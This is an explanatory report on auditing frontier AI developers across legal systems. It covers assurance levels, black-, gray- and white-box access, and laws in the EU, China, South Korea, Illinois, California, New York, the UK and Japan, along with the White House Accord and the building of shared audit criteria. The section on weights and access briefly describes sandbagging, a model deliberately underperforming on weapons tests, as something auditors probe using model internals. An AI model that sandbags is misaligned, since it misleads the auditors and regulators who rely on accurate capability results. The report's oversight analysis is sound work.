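# Auditing AI developers across national legal systems: criteria, evidence and interpretability metrics

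## What an AI audit is and why borders complicate it

An AI audit is a systematic, independent examination of evidence about an AI system, or the company that builds it, against criteria fixed in advance. The auditor then reports a finding. Financial auditors and the officials who certify aircraft have worked this way for generations, but the practice is new for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois law now requires such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that where no law requires them, developers who let outsiders see non-public material usually settle the terms in individual contracts.

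A frontier developer sells the same model under many legal systems. Repeating the whole audit under each one would be expensive and would tie up the few people who can do it. How far one audit can serve several countries depends on who the auditor was, what they examined and how sure they claim to be.

### Audit, evaluation, verification, certification, accreditation

A developer's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, might promise that staff will test every new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In this case, researchers might ask the model a few hundred laboratory questions and score its answers. A verification checks whether a particular claim is true, for example by comparing the dates on the test logs with the release date. An audit can draw on both. The auditor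 uses the promise as the criterion, collects test results, logs, release records and interviews, and reports how far the developer kept the promise.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies publish for this field, defines an audit in much the same way: obtaining relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. The auditor needs the requirements first, because they determine which information is relevant. The vocabulary reserves "verification" for claims about events that have already happened or results that already exist. A developer's claim that its model will be safe in hospitals next year instead calls for "validation", in which the checker confirms that the claim is plausible for an intended use. Many safety claims about AI are also predictions, and an auditor who confirms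 one has confirmed less than the word "verified" would suggest.

The meanings of "evaluation" and "audit" vary. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, and their frontier AI audit combines verifying a developer's safety and security claims with evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards.

Certification and accreditation are formal statements that may follow such work. Certification is a third party's statement about the thing it has assessed, according to Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry in which the European data-infrastructure project reproduces the ISO/IEC wording. For example, a certificate might state that an AI developer's procedures meet ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the former International Accreditation Forum, mentions better-known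 standards such as ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Accreditation applies to the laboratories and certifiers that do the assessing, rather than to the developer. Gaia-X's *Accreditation* describes it as a formal demonstration that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. A national accreditation body might confirm, for instance, that a laboratory can competently test models for hacking skills.

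### Who does the checking

In an internal audit, the developer examines its own work. ISO/IEC also class an audit as internal, or first-party, when a consultant conducts it on the company's behalf and under its control. Internal auditors know the product and can see nearly everything. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend to doubt these auditors' independence and seldom learn what they found.

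A developer that commissions an audit chooses the outside organisation and usually pays it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, describes three services that outsiders provide: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model with their own methods, and lending expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum calls these assessments and expressly leaves broader auditing aside. That caution is sound, because a virologist who spends a week designing questions for a developer has done useful work but has not compared anything against a criterion. Calling that work an "independent audit" in a press release would be misleading.

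The weak point of commissioned audits is the auditor's relationship with the client. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing across nine cases, from aircraft to company accounts. They warned that auditors chosen by the company they audit may be lenient in the hope of another contract. Brundage and colleagues add that AI developers can substantially influence what outsiders test, when they test it and what they publish.

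A regulator that inspects a developer relies on legal powers instead of the developer's consent. Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies are more independent and can access secret material more easily, but that their resources are inflexible. ISO/IEC classifies consumer-protection regulators as second parties, along with purchasers, because both represent the interests of users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A government may also appoint a private auditor, and EU member states designate organisations known as notified bodies, which check certain high-risk AI systems before their makers may sell them.

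### How sure the auditor is

Auditors of company accounts commonly state one of two levels of assurance. An audit of annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, and a lighter examination called a review gives limited assurance. *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), a staff guide to the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for sustainability reports, describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute. Limited assurance is substantially lower but still meaningful to the reader.

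The wording of the conclusion shows the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the information complies with the criteria "in all material respects", meaning that no remaining error is large enough to matter to the people who rely on it. For limited assurance, the auditor reports only whether anything came to light that suggests otherwise, which an auditor can honestly do after examining fairly little evidence. For the biological tests, a reasonable assurance conclusion would be "In our opinion, the developer carried out the tests that its framework requires", and a limited assurance conclusion would be "Nothing we examined led us to believe that the developer failed to carry out the tests that its framework requires".

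The two conclusions require different kinds of work as well as different amounts. Ciferi, a website with guidance for audit practitioners, explains that under ISSA 5000 limited assurance requires a risk assessment for each disclosure, while reasonable assurance requires one for each assertion within a disclosure. A test score in a model's safety report would be a disclosure. Its assertions might be that the testers used the whole set of questions, tested the version on sale and included every failed run.

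Assurance levels do not necessarily rise over time. In January 2025 the IAASB's staff wrote that most jurisdictions that had mandatory sustainability assurance, or were moving towards it, were starting at the limited level and planned to move up. Ciferi reports that the EU dropped its plan to do so in February 2026. If that is right, a country that begins AI audits at a low level cannot assume that they will become more thorough later.

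Brundage and colleagues extend the two-level scale to four AI Assurance Levels. They also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public often believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although the auditor's mandate is narrower. Saying only that a model "passed an audit" invites this misunderstanding, especially abroad, where readers may not know the home country's conventions.

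### Weights, activations and access

Much of the dispute over AI audits concerns how much of the model an auditor may see. A language model's weights are the numbers set by training, often many billions of them, and they stay the same in ordinary use. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with the input.

To see the difference between weights and activations, consider one unit of a toy network with two weights, 0.5 and −1. The unit multiplies each input by the corresponding weight, adds the products, and replaces any negative total with zero. The result is its activation. The inputs 2 and 3 give 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −2, so the activation is 0. The inputs 4 and 1 give 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. The weights are the same in both cases. A large model chains together an enormous number of these steps.

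With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does, but cannot see the model's weights or activations. With white-box access, the auditor can examine both; Brundage and colleagues also include the model's architecture and training data. They place gray-box access between the two. It may cover the model's written intermediate reasoning, samples of internal logs, and logits, the raw scores from which the model derives the probability of each possible next word. These boundaries are not firm even in their paper, where the glossary lists written reasoning and logits as gray-box material but the table of assurance levels puts them alongside black-box access at the lowest level. An audit contract is therefore safer if it names each item the auditor will receive instead of relying on these labels.

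The extra access matters most when a good result is ambiguous. A model that answers weapons questions badly may lack the knowledge, or it may be performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Outputs alone may not distinguish the two, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw on model internals when investigating sandbagging, though whether current methods can settle the matter is a harder question.

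Auditors who could examine every part of one model would still not see most of the company. The developer may run a riskier model internally, or change the public model's filters a week after the audit. Auditors need records, interviews and an account of which systems exist, as well as access to the model, to reach a finding about the developer.

### What changes at a border

AI developers face different rules in each market they enter. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) compares how the EU, the United States and China regulate three uses of AI, including a robotic arm that interprets brain signals to help patients recover movement. In the EU, the AI Act, the medical-device regulation and data-protection law all apply to the arm, and a notified body takes part in the assessment. In the United States, the arm goes through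 the Food and Drug Administration's process for medical devices, where AI-specific guidance is largely non-binding. China requires approval from its device regulator and, in some cases, a further review of the algorithm.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the three systems create incompatible expectations of evidence and audit, because the EU stresses checks before sale, China combines registration with administrative control, and the United States relies on sector-by-sector enforcement after the fact. The American part of that summary fits their own example poorly, since the Food and Drug Administration also examines devices before sale. None of their three cases is a frontier model, but their more basic observation that companies rarely hold evidence of compliance in a form they can take from one jurisdiction to another probably applies to frontier models too.

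When two countries' rules differ without contradicting each other, a developer has extra work but can often meet both by following the stricter one. Contradictory rules are a bigger problem. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how companies manage the digital identities of AI systems, finds that three jurisdictions make incompatible claims that extend beyond their own territory, and that no international mechanism exists to resolve them. It proposes that companies keep a register of each conflict, how they currently handle it and the risk that remains, but this doesn't resolve the conflicts.

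Even where two countries ask for the same thing, a report from one may have no standing in the other. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, again in ISO/IEC's wording, states that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. Its legal effect has to come from another source, such as a statute, a contract or a mutual recognition agreement, under which one jurisdiction accepts audits or test results produced under another's system. A common standard does not ensure that acceptance. In sustainability auditing, for example, the IAASB publishes one international text, but each jurisdiction decides when to require it, what to add and who may do the work. A regulator might therefore accept only the report of the auditor its own law authorises, even if an equally competent auditor elsewhere followed the same text to the same conclusion.

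Many countries may also lack a domestic system that could use a foreign report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assesses 24 countries and finds that most have relatively well-prepared institutions but are weaker in technical evaluation and in verification and compliance. The assessment uses public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would miss confidential government arrangements.

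Evidence may have to stay in the country where it is held. In the case of the robotic arm, China's Personal Information Protection Law treats the brain recordings as sensitive personal information and restricts their transfer abroad, so a European auditor checking how the arm performs on Chinese patients may not be able to simply request a copy. A frontier developer's logs of user conversations can raise the same problem, and details of weapons tests or security systems may raise others. Sometimes the auditor can travel to the evidence, or a local auditor can examine it and send only the result. The foreign regulator then has to rely on a conclusion without being able to inspect the evidence for it.

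Finally, two auditors may disagree even when they receive identical material. Brundage and colleagues use the term inter-rater reliability for the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The Frontier Model Forum gives reasons to expect problems with frontier models: capability tests lack technical standards, small changes in the wording of a question can change the answers, scoring methods can introduce bias, and a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice.

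Two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same model by chance alone. Suppose a rule treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least half of a certain class of tasks, and a model's true success rate is exactly 50%. If two auditors each run 100 independent trials, the standard error of each result is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so scores of 46% and 53% would be unsurprising. In roughly half of such pairs, one auditor would place the model above the threshold and the other below it. More trials would narrow the spread, but they would not help with a rule based on "acceptable" risk, where the auditors have to agree on a judgement as well as a number. Within one country, a regulator or a court can settle the disagreement, but regulators in different countries can each stand by their own auditor. This is a good reason for the World Internet Conference's call for evaluation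 evidence that others can compare, interpret and review.

### The steps of an audit

Stein and colleagues divide audit work into three stages: developing the method and rules, collecting evidence, and judging that evidence in a report. They leave out enforcement. A finer sequence of rule, criterion, auditor, access, evidence, finding and consequence is more useful for cross-border audits, because different laws can interfere at different steps.

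In the example of the biological tests, a legislature passes a rule that developers must follow their own safety frameworks. Someone turns the rule into a criterion, such as a completed test dated before the release. The developer or a public authority appoints an auditor, and a contract or statute gives the auditor access to the model, records and staff. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criterion and issues a finding at a stated level of assurance. Depending on who has the power to act on the finding, the developer may have to correct the problem, pay a fine or stop sales. There may be no consequence if no authority recognises the report.

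## What each jurisdiction requires and who checks it

Among the main markets for frontier models, Illinois appears to be the only one that legally requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In the EU, China and South Korea, officials check compliance themselves, mostly by demanding documents. Six American companies have promised the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but these promises are not legally binding. California and New York require developers to publish statements about their own safety work. No statute in the UK or Japan requires audits of frontier models.

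Nearly all of these arrangements involve some self-declaration, because a regulator or auditor needs a document to check. The arrangements differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company must compare that document with what the company did.

### Inspection by a regulator

Among general-purpose models, the EU AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most heavily. Article 51 presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models too. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, checks compliance, and the Act does not require a private auditor to do so as well.

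Article 55 is brief, and the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail for developers who choose to sign it. A signatory writes a safety framework, reviews it at least once a year and sends the AI Office a report on each model it releases. Independent external evaluators must test the model alongside the developer's own staff, unless the developer shows that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already put through the process. A developer is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

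An auditor could use their results as evidence, but the results do not show whether the company followed its own framework. A developer that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq, a legal news site. Some requests concerned safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests required more than 30 companies to supply summaries of their training data and explain how they comply with copyright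 rules. These companies had neither published the summaries, which are mandatory, nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The explicit commitment to use external evaluations appears in the voluntary Code. The AI Office may have put its question about them only to signatories, or it may regard outside testing as relevant to the Act's own duty to evaluate.

Such a request is legally binding, and a developer that ignores it or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office, and according to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint could lead it to open an inquiry. None of this follows a timetable. A developer might receive several requests in a year or none,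 and receiving none does not mean the AI Office has found it compliant.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools and some medical devices, must go through a separate check before sale, called conformity assessment. Providers assess their own systems for most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring. A notified body takes part in some biometric cases and where product law already requires one. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported the entry into force of the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, Vietnam is stricter and requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes.

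China begins checking generative AI services before they launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the filing, and Article 19 lets officials inspect providers and demand explanations of their training data and algorithms.

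Under the technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The assessment mainly covers prohibited political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A pass therefore gives little evidence about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the kind of risk that the American state laws address. A developer could reuse its training data records or testing staff in both countries, but probably few of the results.

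South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. Article 32 covers systems whose training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by government decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The ministry can demand documents and send officials to investigate a suspected violation. The Act encourages outside verification and certification but does not require an independent audit of these systems.

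### Compulsory private audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The audit requirement applies only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $300 million and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to publish basic information about the model but would not need an auditor. The Illinois law would not cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, though the EU would presume that it poses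 systemic risk.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including danger thresholds, protections, security of the weights and risks from internal use of models. The developer must also review the framework yearly, publish a transparency report with each new model, and send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. The section also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

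Under the Act's text, the compulsory audit does not directly cover incident reporting (section 15), annual registration (section 18) or whistleblower protection (section 20), although Cooley describes it as covering compliance with the whole Act. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor would examine those procedures, without necessarily checking that each incident report reached the state on time.

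Under the Illinois Act, the auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before every release. It releases five models in a year, testing four before release and the fifth three days after. One auditor might find substantial compliance with one deviation, while another might decide that testing after release defeats the purpose of the promise. The Act does not define "substantially" or "material". It also does not specify whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance, although it requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". Anyone who wants to use an Illinois report elsewhere will have to read the required methodology section closely.

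Another limit is that the developer writes much of the standard it has to meet. The Act lists the topics a framework must address but rarely specifies how strict the framework should be on them. A developer with a demanding framework could therefore receive a worse report than one that promised little and did it. But the report must also assess internal controls in detail, so a good auditor could point out weak controls even where the developer kept its promises. Where there are deviations, the report may recommend improvements.

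Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It is unclear whether they can demand the full version. One clause gives them the report "with redactions" on request, but another exempts any unredacted version they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which implies that they may sometimes have one.

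According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must have a disclosure statement on file from that day. The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on the same date, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. An auditor who starts work early in 2028 may have only a few weeks of legally required compliance to examine, unless the developer agrees to include earlier work under its existing framework.

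Section 17 allows federal rules to replace the Illinois ones if the state agency designates them as equivalent. The federal rules must include independent audits of catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, even though the Illinois audit does not cover the section on incident reporting. California has a similar clause, but it applies only to incident reporting and does not require audits. Neither clause provides for accepting an EU or Korean assessment.

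### Voluntary audit under the White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists their companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

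The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the controls work, and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

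Companies have a lot of discretion because they can choose either an auditor or an evaluator, and an evaluator may never look at the company's decisions. The external assessor has to judge whether controls operate "as intended", but the company defines what is intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards.

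Administration officials and the signatories agreed on some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

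This order is awkward for the auditors, who could start work a month before the minimum standards are due. They could use that month to learn how the company works, but would struggle to reach a finding until the company settled the criteria. The dates also do not specify how often the external assessment should recur. The board committee is the only recipient of the results named in the four commitments, which do not require a company to publish a report or send it to the government.

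### Self-declaration in California and New York

California's SB 53 supplied most of the wording for the Illinois law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, has the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Its ten framework topics match those in Illinois almost word for word. Large developers must publish the framework, follow it, review it yearly and summarise their risk assessments in a report with each new model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

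The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and protections, and the transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could probably satisfy both provisions by truthfully describing very limited outside involvement. The law forbids materially false statements, but no independent person routinely checks for them. The attorney general can act on a suspected violation, perhaps after a whistleblower comes forward or an incident exposes a broken promise.

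Earlier proposals in California would have gone further by requiring third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A California Assembly committee that analysed an earlier version of SB 53 described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to ensure safety and accountability.

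New York also came close to requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a requirement for a yearly independent audit of a developer's safety protocol, with a summary report for the public and state officials. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley and Latham & Watkins agree that New York law now requires no independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", but this criticism applies to the whole bill and does not by itself explain why the audit requirement was dropped.

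New York's final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal-use risks and a disclosure statement that large developers renew every two years. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. The office can also add reporting or publication requirements by rule, though this power is better suited to requiring further disclosures than to requiring developers to hire auditors.

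According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise finds a common template in New York, California and Illinois. A developer will probably write one framework for all three states, so the Illinois auditor will be examining the same promises that California and New York enforce. Neither state has to accept the auditor's conclusion, but if the published report describes a material deviation, their attorneys general could use it to begin their own inquiries.

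### No statutory audit duty in the UK and Japan

The UK has no law that requires frontier developers to undergo a safety audit. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models but depends on agreements with the companies for access before release. The Information Commissioner can inspect an AI developer under the Data Protection Act 2018. That power covers how a company handles personal data and would not extend to a general examination of, for example, its protections against biological weapons.

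Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls on businesses to cooperate with government measures. It also allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to offer guidance. The act sets no penalties and does not require anyone to hire an auditor. A developer may still commission an audit in either country, and a customer may demand one by contract.

### The arrangements compared

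| Arrangement | Legal force | Who it covers | Duties to check | Who checks | How often | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | AI Office | No fixed schedule | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55 | Developers that sign | Framework, model reports, external evaluations | External evaluators test models; AI Office reviews compliance | Around each release, with exceptions; yearly framework review by the developer | AI Office |
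| China's generative AI measures | Binding | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment, algorithm filing | Provider or third party, then the Cyberspace Administration | Before launch; inspections at officials' discretion | Cyberspace Administration |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Binding | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations | Risk management, incident response | Ministry of Science and ICT | Investigation when it suspects a violation | The ministry |
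| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, truthful statements | Independent private auditor | Yearly from 2028 | Developer; redacted copy for the public, state agency and attorney general |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six signatories | Internal controls, monitoring and detection | Internal team and external auditor or evaluator | No stated interval | Board committee |
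| California SB 53 | Binding | Same thresholds as Illinois for the main duties | Nearly the same as Illinois, without the audit | Developer; attorney general enforces | Yearly framework review, report with each new model | Public; Office of Emergency Services for internal-use summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Framework and transparency reports as in California, plus a disclosure statement | Developer; attorney general enforces | Yearly framework update, disclosure every two years | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services |
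| UK | No statutory audit duty | Developers that agree to testing | Depends on the agreement | AI Security Institute | Depends on the agreement | Institute and developer |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Binding, without penalties | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperation with government measures | Government may investigate harm | No fixed schedule | Government |

### Compulsory audits or company self-policing

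At the signing of the Illinois bill, its sponsor in the state House, Daniel Didech, argued for it by comparing AI with cars, electricity and air travel. He said each brought great benefits and real risks, and governments responded by "building safeguards" instead of banning the technology or leaving it alone, the Daily Herald reported. The comparison is a good reason for some public oversight, but it doesn't show that this safeguard is the right one. Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs under public rules, whereas an Illinois developer chooses its own auditor and writes much of what the auditor checks.

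California's legislature gave a more specific reason for making reporting mandatory. In its findings for SB 53, it said that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The legislature required only disclosure, although the same reasoning could support compulsory audits, since a developer with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer for one.

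The signatories of the Accord hold that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and say they will carry out the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required". The Western Journal quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who called the commitments a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also reports a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight.

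The Accord's greatest advantage is speed. Its signatories were due to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois can require anyone to do so. Companies can also revise their own controls within days of a new kind of failure, while legislators may need months to amend a statute. The Accord also covers all of the signatories' work, so they don't need a different procedure in each state. The Trump administration has pressed for a single federal law to replace differing state laws, and Wiley Rein sees New York's act as in tension with that effort. But the objection is to differing state laws, and a federal law could still make audits compulsory.

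Cooley says an audit can benefit developers by finding weaknesses before they lead to litigation and by reassuring customers and investors. But the firm also warns that a report may become a "roadmap" for regulators. That risk gives developers a reason to fix problems before the auditor arrives, but also a reason to write vague promises, redact heavily or route sensitive discussions through lawyers.

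The case for legal compulsion is stronger for publication than for audit quality. Illinois forbids financial interests between the auditor and the developer, as well as payment that depends on the result, but it lets a developer rehire an auditor it likes, so Stein and colleagues' concern about lenient auditors remains. An auditor hired under the Accord could be just as competent and might even see more. But if the findings are bad, a developer in Illinois still has to publish at least a redacted version of the report within 30 days, while a signatory of the Accord can keep the report within its board. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a duty to publish would be a sensible place to start.

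## Turning several laws into one set of audit criteria

An auditor who checked a developer separately against the rules of Illinois, New York, California and the EU would ask for many of the same documents four times. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one law or standard to those of another. With one, the auditor can collect the evidence once and use it for every law or standard it is relevant to.

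How much work this saves depends on how well the provisions of different frameworks align, which Howell and Ifayemi call policy interoperability in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*. It is commonly measured by whether complying with one framework makes it easier to comply with the others. Howell and Ifayemi care more about whether countries converge on good practice, and they warn against settling for the lowest common denominator. When they compared eight frameworks in 2024, they found few serious inconsistencies in the documents that developers had to produce, mainly because the frameworks gave so little detail. They warned that inconsistencies could appear as the rules became more specific, and this has since happened with incident reporting.

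### From statute to criterion

The first step is to split each law into single obligations, because one sentence of a statute often contains several. Section 15(c) of the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A crosswalk should list these as two obligations, since a developer could notify one office but not the other.

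For each obligation, the compiler records who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty, how long they have, who receives the result and what would prove compliance. Who must act can vary by obligation, even within one state. In Illinois, a frontier developer too small to need an auditor still has to report incidents. Proof of compliance usually takes the most thought, because statutes rarely specify it. For an incident report, it might be a time-stamped receipt from the regulator and internal messages showing when staff learned of the incident.

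The compiler then compares the laws entry by entry and marks each match as identical, stricter, partial or conflicting:

- Illinois and New York define a critical safety incident in identical words.
- Illinois's deadline of 72 hours is stricter than California's 15 days.
- The EU's list of serious incidents is a partial match for the American definition. The two overlap, but each includes events that the other leaves out.
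- Two rules conflict if obeying one means breaking the other, as when one country demands user logs that another country forbids the developer to export. The four sets of incident rules don't conflict in this way. Where a conflict exists, the compiler can only flag it for lawyers and regulators.

Matching laws by their headings is risky because the same term can appear in different duties. The EU AI Act uses "serious incident" in two separate reporting duties, which the European Commission's draft guidelines (2025) distinguish. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists its deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 if someone may have died, and two for widespread infringements. Someone who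 compiled audit criteria by searching only for "serious incident" could easily apply the Article 73 deadlines for a hospital-software company to a frontier developer.

The final step is to write a criterion that several laws can share. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, recommends the tests in ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, under which criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. He points out that nobody can audit the claim that a system "is fair", but an auditor can check whether a hiring tool's selection rates stay within a defined tolerance across demographic groups. "The developer reports incidents promptly" fails for the same reason. A better version would be:

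> For each event that might be reportable under any applicable law, the developer recorded when its staff first learned the relevant facts, decided within 24 hours which definitions the event met, and sent every required recipient a complete report by that recipient's deadline.

National additions then supply the definitions, deadlines and recipients. The 24-hour limit for the decision is the compiler's own choice, so a developer that took 30 hours would miss the shared criterion without necessarily breaking any law. The auditor should make that distinction clear in the report.

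Each entry should also record which version of the law it came from. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI companies' existing practices with the measures in the Code's third draft. It came out on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code, so anyone who uses it has to check every entry against the final text.

### What a coverage percentage can hide

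With the criteria in place, an auditor can calculate coverage for each jurisdiction:

coverage = criteria met ÷ criteria applicable

If the shared set contains 64 criteria from Illinois law and four depend on an incident that never occurred, the denominator is 60. Counting those four as met would give the developer credit for something nobody tested. Criteria the auditor could not check should stay in the denominator, but the report should list them separately from proven failures.

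The percentage can still mislead. For example, all 60 criteria might apply to two developers in the same year. The first published a framework update late, left the supported languages out of a transparency report and forgot to justify a redaction, so its coverage is 57/60, or 95%. The second's only failure was that it never reported an incident in which someone died, so its coverage is 59/60, or 98.3%.

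The score also depends on how finely the compiler divided the law. If the compiler had split the second developer's missing report into four criteria (a deadline, two recipients and the required content), coverage would fall to 59/63, or 93.7%, even though the developer had done nothing differently. For the same reason, scores of 95% in Illinois and 90% in the EU don't show that the developer complies better in Illinois.

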